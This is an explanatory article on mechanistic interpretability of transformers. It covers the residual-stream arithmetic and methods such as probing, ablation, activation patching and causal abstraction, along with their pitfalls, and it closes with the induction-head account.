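# Theories of how transformers compute internally, and how well they have been tested

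## What does a transformer do in one pass, and what would a theory of it have to explain?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and nearly every large language model now uses it, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A transformer consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the predictions fit a body of text slightly better. This produces a procedure that nobody wrote, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover it by studying the computations inside a network and relating them to its behaviour.

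Anyone with a transformer's weights can calculate exactly what it will output for a given text. Explaining how it produces that output is much harder, and researchers have proposed several accounts, some of which conflict. To judge them, a reader needs to know some of the arithmetic, what kinds of claims an account can make, and what counts as an independent check of one.

### One pass through the network

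Most of the research concerns decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the prompt "Rome is the capital of" has five tokens if each word is one token.

The pass begins by looking up each of the five tokens in the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Many designs then add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is five vectors of length $d$, where $d$ runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each vector is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a running vector to which every later layer adds its output.

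Next comes a stack of identical-looking blocks, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Every block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). In notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, block $l$ updates the stream at position $i$ in two steps:

$$x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}\left(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}\right)$$

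$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\left(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}\right)$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after block $l$, and $x_i^{0}$ is the embedding. The vector $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}$ is the stream in block $l$ after attention and before the MLP layer. The block has $H$ attention heads. $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$, and $\mathrm{MLP}^{l}$ is the output of the MLP layer. These outputs are vectors of length $d$, so they can be added.

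As the brackets show, attention takes in every stream up to position $i$, while the MLP layer takes in only the stream at $i$. The model's prediction comes from the stream at "of", which starts with no information about Rome. If the answer depends on the word "Rome", attention heads must have carried information from there to "of", either directly or through the words in between.

An attention head does this by scoring each position up to the current one and turning the scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, using these weights. One pair of matrices (query and key) determines the weights, and another (value and output) determines what the head copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that where a head takes information from is therefore separate from what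 it does with that information.

The MLP layer is a wide row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} g\left(x \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}}\right) w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$$

Neuron $u$ measures how far the stream $x$ points along its input vector $w_u^{\mathrm{in}}$. A simple nonlinear function $g$ turns this measurement into a number, the neuron's activation. In the original transformer, $g$ replaced negative values with zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector $w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$ by the activation and adds the result to the stream.

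Since every layer only adds, the final stream at the last position, $n$, is one long sum:

$$x_n^{L} = x_n^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} o_n^{l,h} + m_n^{l}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of blocks, $o_n^{l,h}$ is what head $h$ of block $l$ added at that position, and $m_n^{l}$ is what the MLP layer added. For GPT-3 the sum has 193 terms if one counts each attention layer as a whole: one embedding and 192 layer outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

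In the last step, the unembedding, another matrix, $W_U$, turns the final stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, and "Italy" scored 5, "the" 3 and "France" 1, the probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. To generate text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs another pass.

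Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding. The 5 for "Italy" therefore splits into contributions, say 0.5 from the embedding, 3 from attention heads and 1.5 from MLP layers. Much of the research on transformers relies on this split. However, the equations above leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer and again before the unembedding. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain that for a fixed input most of this step folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a common scale factor. A more serious problem is that the terms are not independent. What block 40 adds depends on everything that blocks 1 to 39 added, so a component with a tiny direct contribution may still decide the answer through its effect on later components.

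Without its blocks, a transformer can predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues consider such a model, which has just an embedding and an unembedding. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Given "Rome is the capital of", it could use only "of", and would presumably favour "the".

Current models vary the design of the attention and MLP layers, but these layers still add their outputs to a residual stream. In Llama 3, groups of attention heads share some of their matrices. DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP layer with many smaller ones and sends each token to a few of them.

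### Why the weights are not the explanation

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of the field, compares the problem to reverse engineering software. A compiler turns source code into a binary file of machine instructions without the programmer's variable names. Olah likens a network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor and its activations to the computer's memory. Someone reading the binary might see an instruction that adds 5 to the number at a certain memory address, but they can't tell what the program is doing until they work out whether that address holds a price, a date or a player's score. Similarly, we can read that the weight between dimension 412 of the stream and neuron 1,907 is 0.3, but we learn even less from it about what the network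 is doing.

A network is harder to reverse-engineer than a binary, which was compiled from source code, even if that code is now lost. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah notes that training goes straight from an objective to the weights, with nothing like source code in between, so there may be no original version to recover.

The dimensions of the stream also have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two networks can therefore differ in almost all of their weights and still compute the same function. According to the superposition hypothesis, the stream may also contain more features than it has dimensions.

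Listing the network's output for every possible prompt is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token prompts. A useful theory would be far shorter than the weights and would still predict how the network behaves on prompts not used to build the theory.

### What is represented, what algorithm runs, and where

Suppose a model does answer "Italy". Researchers could make three quite different claims about how.

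One kind of claim is about representation, for example that halfway through the network, the stream at "Rome" contains the information that Rome is in Italy. Another is about the algorithm. The network might retrieve the country for "Rome" and then copy it to the last position. Or it could raise the scores of all country names, because the prompt mentions a capital, and separately raise the scores of everything associated with Rome, so that "Italy" gets the highest total. Both procedures give the same answer here. The third kind of claim is about components and assigns the steps to particular parts, for instance the retrieval to a few MLP layers and the copying to one head. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly separates the last two kinds as the "what" and the "where" of an explanation.

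Evidence for one kind of claim does not automatically support the others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the field with neuroscience, which faced the same problem earlier. Researchers can decode the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. Transformers show a similar gap between the information present and the information used. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers on an arithmetic task and found that the residual stream contained the intermediate results of the textbook formula, but the output positions read only something simpler from it.

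Showing that a component matters is easier than showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disrupts downstream circuits, so someone who saw only the silencing result would overestimate the region's role.

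Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. If that holds generally, a theory that names particular attention heads may be correct about one model but useless for the next, while a theory about the algorithm might apply to both.

Mathematical proofs, like the hand-built constructions in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), narrow down the algorithms a transformer could use but don't show which one a trained network uses. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews results showing that a transformer with realistic numerical precision and no written-out intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to trained models a central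 challenge.

### What counts as a check

Reproduction means rerunning a study on the same model and data, usually with the original code. Replication means repeating it with new code, data or models to see whether the finding holds. An outside assessment is any test of a theory by people who did not propose it, whether or not it repeats an earlier experiment, so a replication by the original team does not count as one.

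Researchers define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code, and "replicability" for work with new data. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, count work with newly written code as reproduction if the code follows the original design. They also cite a survey at a computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell the terms apart.

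A successful reproduction shows that the published numbers follow from the code and data. This is useful, especially if someone reads the code as well as running it. Desai and colleagues describe a 2017 study that reported 91% accuracy in identifying suicidal thoughts from brain scans. Two other researchers went through the analysis and found that information from the test data had influenced the choice of features, and the journal eventually retracted the paper. Interpretability research has similar problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports 51 issues that human reviewers had missed in 30 pieces of research. But a rerun relies on the same assumptions as the original, so if the method gives misleading results, the rerun will reproduce them.

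Replication can expose this because it changes some part of the original study. In another of Desai and colleagues' cases, neural networks that detected pneumonia on X-rays did very well on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but much worse on images from other hospitals. They had partly learned to recognise the hospital, which rerunning the original test would not have revealed. A failed replication is harder to interpret, however. The National Academies stress that it need not mean anyone made a mistake, since it can also uncover a real source of variation. If a second transformer lacks a mechanism that researchers found in the first, the original finding may still be true of the first.

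Outside assessors have less stake in the theory and may choose tests that its authors would not have thought of. An outside assessment that also uses a new method is the most demanding check, but also the most likely to end in an argument about methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, until a third found both partly right. Desai and colleagues suggest that results from more demanding checks should generally take precedence, which is a reasonable default but less helpful in a field where researchers dispute the reliability of the methods.

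### The accounts on offer

Some researchers hold that attention heads run small, identifiable algorithms, and others that learning from examples in the prompt amounts to gradient descent or Bayesian inference. Others treat MLP layers as a store of facts. Some look for meaning in individual neurons, while others think concepts correspond to directions in the residual stream, with more of these directions than there are dimensions. Other accounts use circuits, which are the subsets of components that carry out a single task, or attribution graphs, which trace the steps behind a single answer. A more recent proposal is that transformers keep intermediate results in a shared workspace. Barez and colleagues describe the field's core hypotheses as "not yet rigorously proven".

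## How can a claim about internal computation be tested?

Researchers test most of these accounts with four methods. They probe activations for information, ablate components to see what the network loses, patch activations from one run into another, or combine these steps to trace the circuit behind a task. Probing doesn't change the computation, so it can't show whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. The other methods do change it, so they can show this, but they may push the network into states that never occur naturally.

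### Probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents parts of speech. They run it on sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, and save the activation vector $h$ at each word. They then train the probe to predict the label from $h$, leaving the network's own weights alone, and measure its accuracy on new sentences. A linear probe calculates

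$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $\hat{y}$ contains one probability per label. Training the probe sets the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$.

High accuracy may mean that the network has computed each word's part of speech, or that the probe itself has learned the task by recognising each word from its vector and memorising the usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to distinguish these explanations. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

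Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model that was not a transformer. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an added layer of neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The added layer mostly helped the probe memorise random labels. Selectivity also changed how the model's own layers ranked. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but probes on the second were 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first.

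Control tasks have drawn criticism too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in a control task, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which is not much like real tagging. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.5% on a control task. That would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the other experiments suggested it was the most selective. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probes in their 2026 survey. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) extends the idea to probes that are the difference between two average activations, and compares them with random directions as well as random labels.

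Another control is to run the same probe on an untrained network, whose weights are random. Random layers mix their inputs in many ways, and some of these mixtures happen to make a quantity easy to read. If the probe does just as well on the untrained network, its success on the trained one is no evidence that the network learned anything. Hewitt and Liang meant control tasks to complement such baselines.

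None of these controls can show that later layers use the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what the network loses. Since later layers still need some input, researchers must put something in its place:

- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros.
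- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, chosen at random. Researchers repeat this with many prompts and average the results.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that the last two are quite different. Mean ablation averages the activations and then measures the effect, whereas resampling measures the effects and then averages them.

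Suppose two attention heads, A and B, are in different networks. In each network, the right answer normally beats the runner-up by about 3 logits, and everything except the head contributes −1 to this margin. Head A outputs 3.8 on half the prompts and 4.2 on the rest, and its output is added directly to the margin. Head B outputs −1 or +1 equally often, and a later layer adds four times the absolute value of that output to the margin.

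| | Normal margin | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.8 or 3.2 | −1 | 3 | 2.8 or 3.2 |
| Head B | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

A negative margin means a wrong answer. Head A looks essential under zero ablation but almost irrelevant under the other two methods. Both results are correct in a sense, because the network relies on the boost but the head's output carries very little information about the prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the dataset and keep what is constant. This is useful for isolating one task from general processing such as grammar. Mean ablation can also mislead, as it does for head B. The head's average output is 0, which it never produces on a real prompt, so the later layer receives an input that it never normally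 gets.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as only "slightly more principled" than zeroing, but the choice can matter a lot. One small test, posted on an online forum in 2026, examined a 2-billion-parameter model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One of these directions, or features, responded to repeated words. Zeroing one attention head cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head was driving it. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%. The test covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling, so we can't infer from it how often such reversals happen.

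Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because backup heads sometimes compensate for a missing one.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with that from another, to test whether it causes a change in output. Resample ablation is the version with random prompts, but researchers usually choose a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

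1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but researchers replace one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the model now says "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for the answer. Most patches have only a partial effect, so researchers measure the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$, in all three runs and calculate a normalised score:

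$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

The result depends on what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching won't find the components that detect the language or determine that the answer is a place. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model represents the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum it retrieves.

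The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, patching in the neuron's clean activation restores "Prize", but patching in the head's clean output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. In the other direction, patching either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. By contrast, when two components do the same job, either one can restore the behaviour, and removing just one does no damage.

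The method of corruption also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping words with adding random noise to their embeddings. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. In another task, the two methods picked out different attention heads. They suspect that noise puts the model in unnatural states and recommend swapping words.

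Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another, so it can show whether a head affects the output directly or through a later head.

### Circuit analysis, and a network with a known task

To find the circuit for a task, researchers usually begin by patching components one at a time, then use path patching to see which ones affect one another. Probes can suggest what information each component handles. To check the result, researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit at once and test whether the network still does the task.

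If a circuit reproduces the model's behavior on its own, it is sufficient for that behavior on the prompts tested. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it may not be the smallest sufficient circuit, and that patching results don't show what happens on other kinds of prompts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They suggest testing an explanation by using it to predict something new, such as an unusual failure.

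Darade and Thorat, whose arithmetic study came up earlier, applied all four methods to a task with a known formula. Their transformers received a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and had to give that digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod $B$" means the remainder after division by $B$. For example, if $N = 100$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, then 100 divided by 16 is 6.25, which rounds down to 6, and the remainder after dividing 6 by 16 is 6. Based on the formula, a network might calculate $B^D$, then $N/B^D$, then round the result down and finally take the remainder.

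Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting weights, using numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data.

Darade and Thorat found every step of the formula with linear probes, which they scored by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction. At the token for $D$, in the early layers, the probes scored 1.00 for $B^D$ and 0.96 for both the quotient and its rounded version. For the final answer they scored 0.94, late in the network at an output position. Predicting directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$ scored only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient, so the network had made these two quantities much easier to read.

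The first reason for doubt was that probes could read much of the same information from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for $B^D$, but never more than about a third of it for the quotient.

Next, Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from attending to the $D$ token in selected layers. Blocking all ten layers cut accuracy to 32%, so this route mattered. With layers numbered from 0, blocking layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, and blocking layers 2 to 9 still left accuracy at 91%. Also blocking layer 1 cut it to 35%. The output positions therefore depended mostly on information available at the $D$ token very early. But probes could already read the quotient fairly well at that point, so the ablation didn't show what that information was.

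Darade and Thorat used patching to test whether the $D$ token passes the quotient to the output positions. They took a second prompt, the donor, and replaced only what the output positions received from the $D$ token with the donor's version, in every layer. Suppose the original prompt has $N = 100$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, so the answer is 6, and the donor differs only in having $N = 255$, so its answer is 15. If the $D$ token passes on the quotient, the output positions now receive 15.9 instead of 6.25, and the answer should change. But the models gave the original answer in 100% of cases when the donor differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. When the donor differed only in $D$, they gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore received information from the $D$ token about which digit the prompt asked for, but none about the quotient.

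A circuit search found that about 20% of the candidate attention connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy. In this circuit, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions by mostly separate routes and combined only there. The pattern was nearly identical in all three models.

This is strong evidence against one specific account, in which the network calculates the quotient at the $D$ token and passes it on. Probes alone would have led to the wrong conclusion, because their scores were high and the order of layers was sensible. Darade and Thorat did not work out what the output positions do with the three inputs, so the formula's steps might still take place there. They suggest that the quotient appears at the $D$ token because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so transformations that the output positions need may produce similar quantities elsewhere as a by-product.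 Their models are tiny and do only one task, and large language models may contain more or fewer unused quantities of this kind.

### Causal abstraction

The patching test worked because the formula predicted what should happen when the donor differed in $N$. Causal abstraction generalizes this by requiring interventions on the network to match interventions on the proposed algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables that determine one another, assign each variable to a part of the network, and check whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

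For example, a network that adds three numbers might first calculate $a + b$ and then add $c$. Suppose someone claims that a certain activation holds $a + b$. To test this, they run the network on 1, 2, 3 but copy in that activation from a run on 4, 5, 9. If the claim is right, this changes $a + b$ from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the activation holds $b + c$ instead, the output should be 1 + 14 = 15.

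The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \mathcal{N}(x;\ z \leftarrow z(x')) = \mathcal{A}(x;\ V \leftarrow V(x')) \,\right]$$

$P$ is a set of input pairs. $\mathcal{N}(x;\ z \leftarrow z(x'))$ is the network's output on $x$ when activation $z$ is set to its value from the run on $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm's output after the same change to variable $V$. The bold 1 counts each match as one and each mismatch as zero. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that a score of 100% means the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. Real results are usually lower, and they mention about 85% for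 the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task.

A variable may not correspond to a whole component or neuron. It may instead be a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which some of the same researchers developed, uses gradient descent to find directions that make the network match the algorithm, and then tests them on new input pairs. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For a single direction $v$ of length one, the patch is

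$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h'$ the activation in the other run. This changes how far the activation points along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone.

A search with too much freedom can find a match whatever the network computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear mapping can align a network with any algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only linear mappings, but these can also mislead.

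### Patches that work through an idle pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network of three hidden units. Given an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0, so the output normally depends only on the third. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction $v$ appears to hold the input only because the patch turns variation in the first unit into a change in the second, which is normally inactive.

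Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using a task called indirect object identification. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model keeps track of which name came first, and that the MLP layers contribute little to this. They nevertheless used DAS to look for that information among the neurons of one MLP layer. Patching along the resulting direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7% on average, while patching all of the layer's neurons at once increased it by 8%.

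This is possible because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the space of neuron activations can't affect the output. Part of the direction lay in this disconnected space. Patching that part alone necessarily did nothing, but removing it cut the effect of the patch from 46.7% to 13.5%. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to argue that the direction reveals something the layer has learned.

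DAS worked much better in the residual stream after the same layer. Patching along the direction it found there reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. After removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads could not pick up, patching still reduced the logit difference by 127.5%.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that these are simply facts about how networks represent information. They also object to the test because, in the three-unit network, it would reject the third unit, which is obviously the right answer. The third unit's direction also overlaps with the disconnected space, and they calculate that after removing the overlap, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. They add that the original code rescaled the remaining direction to length one, and they expect this to make the loss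 larger. In fact, with rescaling, the patch gives 5 for both this direction and the misleading one. The test can't tell the two apart in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the effect is small. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got about 4% there and 70% in the residual stream, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to the same signal. Wu and colleagues respond that a percentage reduction can be large even when very little has changed. For example, a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%.

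The two groups agree on the measurements but disagree about what to call them. Requiring high interchange accuracy would have meant rejecting the GPT-2 direction. But the three-unit network has perfect interchange accuracy along the misleading direction, so a high score can't be sufficient evidence.

Grant and colleagues showed that several common interventions, including DAS, move activations away from the values they take naturally. They consider this harmless for many claims if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but not if it activates a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These did nothing on any of the test prompts, but unnatural activations could trigger them. For the three types of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, DAS relied mainly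 on the planted pathways in 81–100% of its successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she", apparently because they were easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism.

Liu and Chen then looked for signs of the same problem in the original models, which had no planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons being outside their normal range. In one unusual setting, where they barred DAS from the most obvious directions in the model Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. These figures suggest that ordinary patching is safer than the planted pathways imply, at least on simple tasks. However, when Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range and made only the combination unusual, the check caught at most 2.6% of the interventions that succeeded through them.

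## Do attention heads carry out identifiable algorithms?

Some attention heads do carry out identifiable algorithms. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Researchers have worked out its algorithm from the weights of a small transformer, and many groups have since found induction heads in larger ones. There is much weaker evidence for the broader claim that these heads account for most in-context learning.

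### Where a head attends and what it adds

Elhage and colleagues multiply the two matrices that determine where a head attends into one query-key matrix, and the two that determine what it adds into one output-value matrix:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head at position $i$ gives each position $j$ up to $i$ the score $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the head adds

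$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the stream. For a fixed set of attention weights, the output is a linear function of the streams, so ordinary matrix algebra is enough to trace its effect.

### One layer works like a lookup table

Elhage and colleagues first applied this to transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. Let $t_j$ stand for the token at position $j$, so that $W_E t_j$ is its embedding. Putting the embeddings into the formula above and multiplying by the unembedding $W_U$ gives the logits at position $i$ as a sum over paths:

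$$\mathrm{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\; W_U W^{h}_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output, the only path in a model without blocks. Every other term is a path from the current or an earlier token through one head. For each head, the matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ lists how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another, and $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ lists how strongly one token attends to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but every entry has a clear meaning.

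Together, the two matrices encode rules that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current token is 'in', raise the score of 'mind'". If the same head also learns "keep … at bay", it must raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as well, because what it adds after attending to "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models, and someone who saw only the output would find them baffling.

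Ten of the 12 heads in one of these models seemed to copy tokens, since attending to a token generally raised that token's score.

### How two heads make an induction head

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads can use what the first layer's heads added to the residual stream. This output can enter a second-layer head through its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition moves information in two hops, as if there were an extra head. In the two-layer model they analysed, V-composition had little effect on the predictions, but K-composition was essential.

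Suppose a head in the first layer always attends to the previous token. Leaving out the other heads, the stream at position $j$ is then

$$x_j = W_E\, t_j + W^{\mathrm{prev}}_{OV} W_E\, t_{j-1}$$

and the score that a second-layer head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ includes the term

$$(W_E\, t_i)^{\top}\; W^{\mathrm{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\mathrm{prev}}_{OV}\; (W_E\, t_{j-1})$$

This term compares the current token with the token just before position $j$. If it is large whenever the two are the same, the head attends to whatever came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. For example, take the sequence A B C A, where the pattern suggests B as the next token:

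1. At B, the previous-token head reads A from the position before and adds a vector that encodes "the previous token was A". It adds similar vectors at the other positions, so the stream at C records B, and the stream at the second A records C.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query encodes the current token, A. Its keys encode the previous token at each position, and only the key at B matches. If the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, the head puts 98% of its attention on B.
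3. Through its output-value matrix, the induction head reads the identity of B and adds a vector to the stream at the second A. The unembedding turns this vector into a higher logit for B.

A single layer can't do this, because its attention scores depend on the tokens at $i$ and $j$, but the token that matters is at $j-1$. The rule also works for any A and B, so it is more than a table of common phrases. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also found that the induction heads' weight matrices for matching and copying had mostly positive eigenvalues, as the theory predicts.

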